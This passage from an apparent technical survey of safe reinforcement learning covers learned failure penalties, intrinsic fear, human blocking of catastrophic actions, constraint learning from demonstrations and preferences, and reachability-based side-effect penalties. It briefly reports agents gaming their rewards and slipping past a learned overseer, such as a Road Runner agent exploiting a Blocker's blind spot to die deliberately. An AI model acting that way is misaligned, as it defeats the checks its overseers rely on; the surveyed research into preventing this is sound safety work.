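The practical algorithm is much simpler. The agent records the lowest and highest returns it has estimated for any state. When it enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest minus the highest. If its estimates have ranged from −3 to 8, the next failure gives a reward of −11. This treats $K$ as 1, which is too high when outcomes are uncertain, but repeated failures lower the estimates, which increases the penalty. Because the recorded range can only widen, the penalty never shrinks, so one badly inflated estimate early in training would raise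 it permanently.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this in three environments:

- In a small grid with one lava square, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its choice 25% of the time. Across fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty was a good compromise over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. It also grew when the researchers made random actions more frequent.
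- In a harder version of a Safety Gym task, any collision ended the episode. Over ten runs, TRPO failed far less often with the learned penalty than without it. It also failed less often than CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, both with a cost limit of zero. It earned less reward than they did but still learned to reach the goal.
- With a single large pillar in the way, making between none and half of the actions random had little effect on the failure rate.

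In the Safety Gym test, ordinary TRPO lost only one point for a collision, so the comparison doesn't show that the learned penalty beats a well-chosen fixed one. The learned policies were also very risk-averse, taking long detours around hazards. The method treats every unsafe state as equally bad and applies only where failure ends the episode. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same rule and stresses that it adds no settings to tune.

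### Intrinsic fear

A penalty that is large enough in theory can still stop working because the agent forgets it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the return of each action with a neural network. A DQN usually trains on a store of recent experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid a cliff, newer experience replaces its old falls in the store, the network's estimates drift, and the agent falls again. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the network no longer trains on any examples of it.

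Lipton and colleagues' remedy was a second network, the *fear model* $F$, which predicts how likely a catastrophe is within the next $k$ steps. It learns from two permanent collections of states, one from the last $k$ steps before each catastrophe and one from safer moments. Each training batch draws half its examples from each collection, so the dangerous states never disappear. The DQN's target for the return of an action then becomes

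$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The penalty could discourage useful behaviour near the danger. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward per step falls by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ if the original best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This limit is reassuring only if $\lambda\varepsilon$ is small. With $\lambda = 40$, which they used in one experiment, even $\varepsilon = 1\%$ allows a loss of up to 0.4 per step.

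That experiment used a game in which the player earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. The ordinary DQN learned to avoid the edge but later fell again periodically. All the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing an ordinary DQN its past catastrophes more often did not help.

In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, some runs with a small $k$ went badly. In those runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when the pole could no longer be saved. Lipton and colleagues did better with $k = 20$. A warning that starts inside the backward reachable tube comes too late, so $k$ must be larger than the number of moves between failure becoming unavoidable and failure happening. But the fear model also marks states from which the agent could have escaped by acting better.

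The fear model raised the score in each of three Atari games. But in *Seaquest*, the agent died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way to trade lives for points.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) continued this idea in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. They generated the fear signal with a network that has an added memory, inspired by the early development of the amygdala. The signal deterred the agent from states that end the episode. Changing the signal's threshold produced a range of behaviour that they compared to anxiety disorders.

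### Too small, too large

Penalties that people choose by feel can be far too small. Suppose a car earns one point per kilometre and nothing while parked. With a collision penalty of 100, driving scores higher than parking as long as the car averages more than 100 kilometres between collisions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) estimates this break-even distance for published reward functions. Even under the strictest of them, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

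If the penalty is raised to a million points, however, the car may settle on staying parked before it has learned to drive. An untrained car might crash every 100 metres, so almost anything it tries scores much worse than not moving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it as the policy improves. Lipton and colleagues also phased in their penalty, because this made training more stable.

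A gradual increase doesn't help if every route carries some risk. If the best possible driver still crashes once in a million kilometres, any penalty above a million points makes parking the best policy. Massiani and colleagues' result that larger penalties are harmless doesn't apply here, and they expect penalties to reduce performance. A catastrophic outcome doesn't always make an agent cautious, either. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026), agents that maximise expected reward play safe in some states but gamble in others near catastrophe. Gambling can be sensible where playing safe would only postpone failure.

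Large penalties also make learning harder. With a penalty of 15,100, as in the table for $H = 500$, a 1% error in the network's estimate of the penalty is 151 points, more than the agent could earn from the task. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though larger ones are equally good in theory.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The drone earned at most one point per step and lost a fixed amount for each step on which it broke a limit on its position, speed or tilt. They compared this with training that used a safety filter, where the drone was penalized each time the filter corrected its action and always started from a safe state.

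| Training | Steps that broke a limit in training | Final return, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.8% | 200 |
| Penalty 0.01 | 78.0% | 208 |
| Penalty 0.1 | 67.0% | 210 |
| Penalty 1 | 74.5% | 199 |
| Safety filter, correction weight 1 | 0.22% | 214 |

With penalties above 1, training did not converge. The differences in final return are small compared with the spread between trials, and all the returns come from tests with the filter on. The difference in violations during training is much clearer. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter. The drone also came to depend on the filter, and without it the return of the policy in the last row fell from 214 to 31.

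An engineer can often tell from the results whether a penalty is too small or too large. If it is too small, the agent earns a high reward but keeps failing after learning has levelled off. If it is too large, the agent stops failing but earns about what it would by doing nothing, so it helps to calculate the return for doing nothing before training starts.

### Penalties or constraints

If the agent must never fail and some policy can achieve this, a large enough penalty gives the same best policies as a constraint with a limit of zero. The penalty is then attractive because it works with any ordinary learning algorithm and avoids the oscillations of a Lagrangian method. But, like the delivery robot's fine, the penalty must change when the rewards change.

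If the designers accept some risk, a constraint is the better choice. Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty can't reliably produce a policy with a chosen level of risk, for the same reason that no fixed fine made the delivery robot take the risky route on exactly 40% of trips. A constraint is also more useful when some risk is unavoidable, because the designers can set a limit that a good policy can meet. A very large penalty would push the agent to reduce the risk further, almost however much worse it did the task as a result.

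Neither approach prevents failures during training. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a perfect safety filter would, and that it need not reduce the reward. The filter changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the safe set. An agent trained with the filter can eventually do as well as the best policy that never fails, without any penalty. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, the filtered agents broke no safety limits during training and by the end earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. The proof requires the filter to know the whole safe set, whereas a penalty requires only the failure set and a rough idea of how long failure takes. Penalties are most useful in a simulator, where failures during training harm no one.

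## Learning what is unsafe from people

Penalising failure requires a defined set of failure states, and for many harms nobody can write down that set. As Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, a friend who makes toast in someone else's kitchen knows not to break the plates. A household robot doesn't know this, and its owner could easily forget to mention it. But people recognise harm when they see it, so a robot might learn the rule from them. They can block its dangerous actions, label imagined behaviour, demonstrate the task safely, or compare two attempts.

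### Blocking dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017), a person watched an agent learn and blocked every action they considered unacceptable. The person sent a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent received a penalty. Each state and proposed action went into a data set, labelled 1 if the person had blocked the action and 0 otherwise. A neural network called the *Blocker* learned to predict these labels, which gave a cost function without anyone having to define danger. Once the Blocker was accurate on examples it hadn't trained on, it replaced the person.

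The tests used three Atari games, each with one outcome that counted as a catastrophe. The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Saunders and Sastry themselves watched the agents for about four and a half hours. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

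Agents that received a penalty without blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned, as Lipton and colleagues' agents did. The Blocker doesn't depend on the agent's memory, and it stopped even a Pong agent that had trained to enter the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then replays the easy first level. An early Blocker mostly prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger because the corner looked different from its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the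 average death rate by a factor of 20. An agent that seeks reward will tend to find the errors in a learned cost function, so accuracy on past examples is weak evidence of safety.

The labour required is easy to estimate:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N.$$

$t$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations the person has to watch per catastrophic example, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year of the person's time, because agents took about 100 million frames to reach all the ledges they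 could fall from.

These estimates describe the methods of 2017, and later methods divide the work between people and agents differently. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method called RLIF that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be nearly optimal. In the paper's own method, a second agent learns when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, while a person remains ready to take over.

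A person can block only the dangers they recognise in time. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes a player can avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. When the coarse car is travelling at speed 4, a person who first intervenes six cells from the wall is too late. A cautious person who makes it brake at 20 cells teaches the Blocker to brake ten cells earlier than necessary. The labels therefore record where the person believes the backward reachable tube begins.

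### Labelling imagined behaviour

A person can block an action only after the agent has come close to danger. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead ask people about behaviour that hasn't happened. Their method, ReQueST, has five steps:

1. Train a model of the dynamics on recorded behaviour, such as random movements.
2. Use the model to generate imagined runs.
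3. Ask a person to label each step of these runs as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several classifiers on the labels, and repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
5. Let the agent plan its actions using the model and the classifiers.

The classifiers' average prediction determines the reward for a step:

$$\hat{R} = p_{\text{good}}R_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{neutral}}R_{\text{neutral}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}R_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

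If the three rewards are 1, 0 and −10, a step with a 90% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe gets −1. ReQueST combines danger and the task reward into a single number this way, but $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ could also be used as a separate cost function.

ReQueST generates four kinds of imagined run. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) illustrates them with a car racing game in which the car must stay on the road.

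| What the run maximises | Why a person should label it | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the classifiers | The label is likely to change their predictions | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
| Predicted reward | The classifiers may wrongly rate bad behaviour as good | Followed the road around a bend |
| Predicted danger (lowest reward) | Ordinary behaviour contains few unsafe states | Left the road as quickly as possible |
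| Difference from earlier runs | The classifiers may have missed whole areas | Stood still |

Each run $\tau$ maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$, where $J$ is one of these four measures and $p(\tau)$ is the run's probability under the model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the runs realistic, while a small $\lambda$ allows runs that could never happen but may be more informative.

In their main safety test, Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods that collect labels only on real behaviour. An agent trained in one corner of a square, near its goal, and then had to reach the same goal from the opposite corner, with a trap in between. Agents using the other methods never encountered the trap in training. Those methods classified no unsafe states correctly, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's classifiers identified every unsafe state, and its agent never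 entered the trap.

Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that an agent limited to realistic runs should fail. When they let the comparison method ask about random positions anywhere in the square, it also learned, but more slowly. So in this test most of the benefit came from asking about places the agent hadn't reached. The choice of runs mattered more in the racing game, where ReQueST clearly beat random imagined runs, and realistic runs worked best.

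Imagined runs could greatly reduce the labour that Saunders and colleagues estimated, because they can be steered towards danger. If half the steps a person sees are dangerous, $\rho$ is 2, so collecting 120 dangerous examples means viewing 240 steps. At 0.8 seconds per step, that takes just over three minutes.

The "users" in these experiments were programs that labelled every step correctly, so the results don't show how well people would judge imagined behaviour. The agent may enter unsafe states while making the random movements used to train the model. Reddy and colleagues reply that one model can serve many later tasks, and that it could be trained on safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead of random movements. But a model trained only on safe behaviour may predict accidents badly, which is why the recordings for the bag of sweets had to include spills.

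### What an expert avoids

People often find it easier to do a task safely than to label examples of danger. *Inverse constraint learning* uses their demonstrations to infer what is prohibited. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward, it assumes the task's reward is known and looks for high-reward behaviour that the expert avoided. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) was an early attempt to find a constraint shared by several tasks.

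Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a courtyard as quickly as possible. The direct route runs over three squares, A, B and C, and B has a flower bed on it. A human expert steering the robot goes round all three. The detour shows that at least one of them is forbidden, but seven combinations of forbidden squares would explain it.

Kim and colleagues treat the search for a constraint as a game between two players. In round $i$, the policy player finds the best policy that is at least as safe as the expert, $\pi_E$, under the current cost function $c_i$:

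$$\pi_i = \arg\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le J_{c_i}(\pi_E).$$

The constraint player then chooses, from a class of candidates $\mathcal{C}$, the cost function that best separates the policies found so far from the expert:

$$c_{i+1} = \arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{j \le i} \left[J_c(\pi_j) - J_c(\pi_E)\right] - R(c),$$

where the term $R(c)$ keeps the choice stable. In the courtyard, the first policy drives straight across, so the constraint player puts a cost on A, B and C. The next policy has to go round, like the expert, and the game can end there. The robot now behaves safely, but it has learned that two harmless squares are forbidden.

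After enough rounds, the game produces a cost function whose best policy earns at least as much as the expert and is almost as safe under the true constraint. This holds even if the expert isn't optimal, provided the true constraint is among the candidates. But the guarantee covers only the demonstrated task. Many learning methods also keep some randomness in the policy, so the learner occasionally visits every square it can reach. The constraint player then benefits from forbidding every square the expert didn't visit.

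Demonstrations of more tasks narrow down which squares could be unsafe. If an expert delivers a parcel to A, then A must be safe, and three combinations of unsafe squares remain. If an expert also delivers one to C, only B can be unsafe. Kim and colleagues' multi-task version therefore trains one policy for each task and looks for a single cost function that all the experts satisfy. If no task gives an expert a reason to enter a square, its safety remains uncertain.

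Identifying the true constraint exactly takes a lot of data. Kim and colleagues' sufficient condition requires one distinct optimal expert for each state-action pair, and each expert must earn less reward because of the constraint. For the coarse car's 120 states and three actions, that means 360 experts. They consider exact identification too strong a goal, because an agent needs the constraint to be correct only in the states its tasks are likely to reach. If future tasks resemble the demonstrated ones, the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

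One experiment tested whether a network could learn where a maze's walls are from tasks done by a simulated four-legged robot. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one carried a penalty. A network trained on one task learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

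The choice of demonstrations matters as well as their number. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks the start and goal positions where the expert's route should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the courtyard, it would make sense to ask for a delivery to A before asking for another one across the yard.

A good expert avoids states where harm occurs and also states where it has become unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues proved that the constraint learned from the expert's demonstrations therefore covers the whole backward reachable tube, which is the set of all states from which harm can't be avoided.

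### Learning without unsafe data

In the game, the learner has to try policies that may break the constraint, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by learning a model of the dynamics from the safe demonstrations. They change the expert's actions slightly, use the model to predict the next $H$ steps, and compare the result with the expert's own on the measure

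$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r(s_h,a_h) + \gamma^H V(s_H).$$

$V(s_H)$ is the best return still available from the last state without breaking the constraint. The score includes it because a change may earn more at first but lead to a state where little further return is available. If the expert is optimal and the model is exact, any change that scores higher must break the constraint at some step, because otherwise the expert could have earned more by making the same change. These imagined violations serve as unsafe examples.

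The argument fails if the expert overlooked a better route, because the method then treats that route as forbidden. The argument also shows only that at least one step in the run was unsafe, while the method raises the average cost of all the steps. Zhang and colleagues report that a large share of those steps were unsafe in their experiments.

Each learned map's score on four simulated mazes was the area that both it and the true map marked as unsafe, divided by the area that either map marked as unsafe. A perfect map scores 1. The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the leading alternative, ICSDICE, which also learns from recordings that may include violations. The test marked the riskiest 15% of positions as unsafe for every method, so the scores measure how well each method located the danger, but not how well it could estimate how much of the maze was dangerous.

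On five simulated robots, agents trained with the new constraints took between 35% and 97% fewer unsafe steps than agents trained with ICSDICE. For one four-legged robot, the average fell from 87.5 unsafe steps out of 1,000 to 2.8. Reward was lower on three of the five robots. The method needs a known reward and a model that is accurate slightly away from the demonstrations.

### Rules about order

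A rule such as "avoid blue until you have reached green" applies to a whole run rather than to single states. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such rules as formulas in temporal logic. It uses the same two-player game, but with a genetic algorithm as the constraint player. The algorithm combines and alters candidate formulas, and selects for short ones that reject many of the learner's runs and none of the expert's. The policy player then trains under the selected formula, and its state includes a record of how much of the formula the run has satisfied.

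In one navigation task, the true rule was to stay away from red at all times and from blue until reaching green. In terms of the distance to the nearest region of each colour, the true and learned formulas were

$$\mathbf{G}(d_{\text{red}} > 0.2) \wedge (d_{\text{blue}} > 0.25 \ \mathbf{U}\ d_{\text{green}} < 0.08),$$

$$(\mathbf{G}(d_{\text{red}} > 0.205) \wedge d_{\text{blue}} > 0.267)\ \mathbf{U}\ d_{\text{green}} < 0.081.$$

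Cho and colleagues learned the rule from 20 demonstrations. Of the new runs that satisfied the learned formula, 1.3% broke the true rule. For a rule that required visiting red, green and blue in order, the figure was 18.5%. The trained policies didn't always satisfy the learned formulas, so their total violation rates were higher. Methods that learn costs for single states did much worse on these tasks. An engineer can also read a formula and notice a wrong order or threshold.

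### Demonstrations from real people

In most of these experiments, the expert was another program. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded people steering robots with a keyboard in four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 40 runs per task. The people never incurred a cost. The table compares their results with those of an agent that ignores safety and two methods that learned from the recordings. VICRL infers a probability distribution over constraints. SafeQIL, Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method, lowers the estimated return of states that look unlike the demonstrations, without inferring a constraint. Each entry gives reward, then cost.

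| Task | People | Ignoring safety | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 11.4, 0 | 27.5, 49 | 21.9, 63 | 5.3, 34 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3, 0 | 58.8, 392 | 26.3, 5 | 27.1, 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1, 0 | 19.5, 299 | −14.1, 35 | −3.8, 70 |
| Push a box | 7.5, 0 | 1.5, 245 | −9.1, 56 | −0.6, 57 |

VICRL did very well at circling, where the only hazard is a boundary. When reaching goals, it caused more harm than the agent that ignored safety, so it had failed to learn much of the danger. In the button task it was safer but earned far less reward than people did, which suggests it had also forbidden much of what the task required. SafeQIL always reduced the cost, though never to the limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues used in Safety Gym. Forty safe runs were evidently too few for either method to learn what the people knew about the hazards.

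### Comparing two attempts

Some people can't demonstrate a task but can tell which of two attempts was more dangerous. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn both a cost function and its limit from such comparisons, together with a label for each run that says whether it was acceptable. The usual way to learn from comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If $\hat{C}(\tau)$ is the learned total cost of a run, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

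$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat{C}(\tau_1) - \hat{C}(\tau_2)}}.$$

To learn the limit, Li and colleagues imagine a run that lies exactly at the limit and give it a cost of zero. They treat "acceptable" as a preference for the actual run over the imaginary one, so acceptable runs should have costs below zero and unacceptable runs should have costs above it.

A model can get every comparison and label right and still misjudge whether a policy is safe. Suppose a policy's true cost is 10 in nine runs out of ten and 200 in the tenth, and the limit is 25. The average cost is 29, which is over the limit. A learned model might give the nine good runs −3 each and the bad one +3. It ranks and labels all ten correctly, but its average is −2.4, which makes the policy look safe. Li and colleagues argue that this is common because one collision often leads to others, so a few runs have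 very high costs.

Their remedy raises the estimated cost of unacceptable runs by training the model to score them above a positive number $\delta$ instead of just above zero. While the policy trains, they adjust $\delta$ until the predicted share of unacceptable runs matches the share that people report. But matching the share doesn't guarantee the right average. In the example, the model already predicts the correct share, 10%, so the adjustment would leave the error in place.

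The remedy still worked well in the experiments. The table shows two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. RLSF, an earlier method, learns from people's judgements of segments of a run and labels each step as safe or unsafe.

| Source of the constraint | Reaching goals: reward | Cost (limit 20) | Pressing buttons: reward | Cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost function | 23.5 | 20.7 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
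| Li and colleagues' method | 23.4 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 37.5 |
| Standard Bradley–Terry model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 50.8 |
| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 | −2.0 | 4.3 |

The standard model exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks, as the argument about averages predicts. RLSF was too cautious, probably because its cost function overestimates danger. A judgement about a whole segment doesn't identify the step that caused the problem, so harmless steps can get the blame. Li and colleagues assume that people's answers are correct and consistent, which is a strong assumption when comparisons are close.

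### Finding errors in a learned cost function

When a cost function marks harmless states as unsafe, the agent typically has a low cost but gets much less reward than the people who demonstrated the task. An engineer can check for this problem by holding back some demonstrations from training and counting how many of their steps the cost function forbids. If the demonstrators were safe, each forbidden step is a false alarm. Demonstrations of a different task make a better test because they include states that the original demonstrators had no reason to enter.

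A danger that nobody labelled doesn't show in the cost curve, just as collisions with the vase in Safety Gym don't show when they carry no cost. Rare dangers may not appear in the data at all. If a danger arises at random once in 100,000 steps on average, there is an 82% chance that 20,000 labelled steps contain no example of it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a person would have to watch about 300,000 steps. That would take 67 hours at 0.8 seconds per step and might yield only one example, whereas the Blocker needed 120 to learn the simple catastrophe in Pong.

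## Defining danger without a list of failures

People can label only the dangers they think of or come across. A general criterion might cover the rest, and the usual candidate is irreversibility. Breaking a vase, crashing a helicopter and deleting the only copy of a file are very different harms, but none of them can be undone.

### Being able to return home

Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other. Few physical environments are ergodic, so Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to remain able to return to its starting state with a chosen probability $\delta$, the *safety level*. Requiring certainty would rule out nearly every policy, as with the car whose brakes sometimes fail.

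Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time $T$, perhaps because its fuel is running low. A policy $\pi_o$ for the outward journey is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\left[\Pr\left(\text{the agent gets back to } s_0 \text{ by following } \pi_o \text{ until } T \text{ and then } \pi_r\right)\right] \ge \delta.$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state, $P$ is the true dynamics, and $\beta$ is the agent's belief about those dynamics. The recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so with $\gamma = 0.999$ it comes after about 1,000 steps on average.

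The definition doesn't refer to any specific harm, but someone has to choose the home state. The coarse car has no reverse gear, so if home is its starting cell, every policy that moves the car is unsafe. If home is any state where the car is parked short of the wall, the states from which the car can't get home are exactly the backward reachable tube, the 20 states from which a crash is certain.

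### Not knowing the way back

The agent has to choose a return policy without knowing the true dynamics. Suppose a robot can enter a cellar with two exits, one leading home and the other into a trap, and it doesn't know which is which. A way home certainly exists, but any one return policy gets the robot home with probability only one half. Moldovan and Abbeel use an example like this to show that it isn't enough for each possible environment to contain some route back.

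Averaging over the possible environments doesn't work either. Suppose the only way back is over a ledge, and there is an 80% chance that the ledge is low enough for the robot to climb. In the average environment, each attempt to climb succeeds 80% of the time, so a robot that keeps trying always gets home. But if the real ledge is too high, every attempt fails, so the robot's actual chance of getting home is only 80%.

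The proof that checking for a δ-safe policy is NP-hard uses an environment where the way home passes a series of barriers with three gates each. Whether a gate is open depends on an unknown yes-or-no fact, and the same fact may open a gate at one barrier and close a gate at another. The agent has a chance of getting home exactly when some combination of facts opens at least one gate at every barrier. Deciding whether such a combination exists is 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem.

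Moldovan and Abbeel get round the difficulty with a stricter condition that is easier to check. They use the average dynamics $p$ but subtract something wherever the agent is unsure:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\left[\min\{0,\ P(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\}\right].$$

For the ledge, $\sigma = -2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = -0.32$ per attempt. If $v$ is the estimated probability of getting home, then $v = 0.8 + 0.2v - 0.32$, which gives $v = 0.6$. The estimate is too pessimistic, but it can never be too optimistic. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

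1. Update the belief with what the agent has just observed.
2. Find the best return policy from every state, along with the cautious estimate $v$.
3. Find the outward policy that explores the most while keeping the average of $v$, corrected for uncertainty on the way out, at or above $\delta$.
4. Take one action and start again.

Step 3 is a constrained MDP, which a linear programme can solve.

### Cliffs and craters

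The first experiments used grids in which each square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighbouring squares. In one example, an agent using a version of the optimistic method R-MAX jumped into pits and got stuck, while the safe agent uncovered the whole map. Adding the safety constraint also increased the share of the map that the agent explored on randomly generated grids.

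The second experiment simulated a rover on an area of Mars measuring two kilometres by one. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. It started with rough heights from satellite images and measured nearby ground more accurately. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty (entropy) about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
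|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Without a constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. It did just as badly with a constraint of 0.98 based on the average dynamics, so the correction for uncertainty mattered. These results are good evidence that caution can help exploration where mistakes are permanent. However, the largest gain came with a constraint that allows a 30% chance of losing the rover, which few operators would accept.

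### Does safety belong to states or to policies?

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that no set of safe states can replace their definition. In their counterexample, a robot leaves home by an action that takes it to state B with probability 0.8 and wrecks it with probability 0.2. From B it can go home, or step to a harmless neighbouring state and back. It can also take action $c$, which leaves it in B with probability 0.9 and wrecks it with probability 0.1. One policy, which is safe at level 0.8, goes to B and then moves back and forth between B and the neighbouring state. Another goes to B and repeats $c$ until the robot is wrecked. Because both policies pass through B, Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that only policies can be called safe or unsafe, and that B itself is neither.

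As stated, the example does not fully support the conclusion. Under the definition of the backward reachable tube, B is safe because a robot there can avoid disaster forever, and banning $c$ in B separates the two policies. But if the safety level is 0.7, the robot may take $c$ once, since $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, but not twice, since that lowers the probability of survival to 0.648. A rule that allows $c$ in B cannot enforce this limit, because it allows $c$ any number of times.

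Adding memory to the state solves this version of the problem, as with the car's average speed. If the state also records the probability of having survived so far, the robot may take $c$ in (B, 0.8) but not in (B, 0.72).

But memory of the past isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot left or right, and on either side it can take an action that has a 40% chance of wrecking it. A policy that takes the action only on the left has a 20% risk, which meets a safety level of 0.8. A policy that takes it on both sides has a 40% risk, which is too high. Once the coin has sent the robot left, its state, history and action are the same under both policies, which differ only in what the robot would have done on the right.

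So the conclusion is correct when the designers accept some average risk. They could still assign each side a share of the risk in advance and store it in the state, but choosing the shares is then part of choosing the policy. If they accept no risk and know the dynamics, a set of states is enough, because a policy is safe exactly when it never enters a state from which the return might fail.

### Counting the options an action removes

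A test that asks only whether the agent can return has another weakness. An agent that has broken one vase can't restore the starting state, so it has nothing more to lose by breaking another hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count how many states an action puts out of reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

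$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r = 1$, this is simply the best available probability of getting there. *Relative reachability* compares the current state $x$ with a baseline state $b$, such as the one that would have resulted from doing nothing. It is the average loss of reachability over all states $y$, with gains counted as zero:

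$$d_{RR}(x; b) = \frac{\sum_{y} \max\{0,\ R(b; y) - R(x; y)\}}{\text{number of states}}.$$

The agent receives its ordinary reward minus $\beta\, d_{RR}$, where $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty.

In a simple example, a box sits against the back wall of a room four cells wide. A robot can push the box along the wall but can't get behind it to push it away, so a box in a corner stays there. The box starts in position 2. For simplicity, only pushes count as steps and only the box's position counts as the state. If the robot pushes the box left into the corner, three of the four positions become unreachable, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ the relative reachability penalty is 0.75. If it pushes the box right to position 3, all four positions remain reachable and the penalty is 0. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the penalty is 0.68 for the left push and 0.05 for the right push, which is now penalized because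 it moves the box further from positions 1 and 2.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this from reaching states to achieving goals. Their concern is a designer who gives the agent the wrong reward and wants to correct it later, which is pointless if the agent has already destroyed what the right reward depends on. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the highest return the agent could still earn from $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

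$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

In the box example, suppose each of four auxiliary rewards gives one point for every step the box is in a particular position, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table shows the highest return the agent can still get from each reward.

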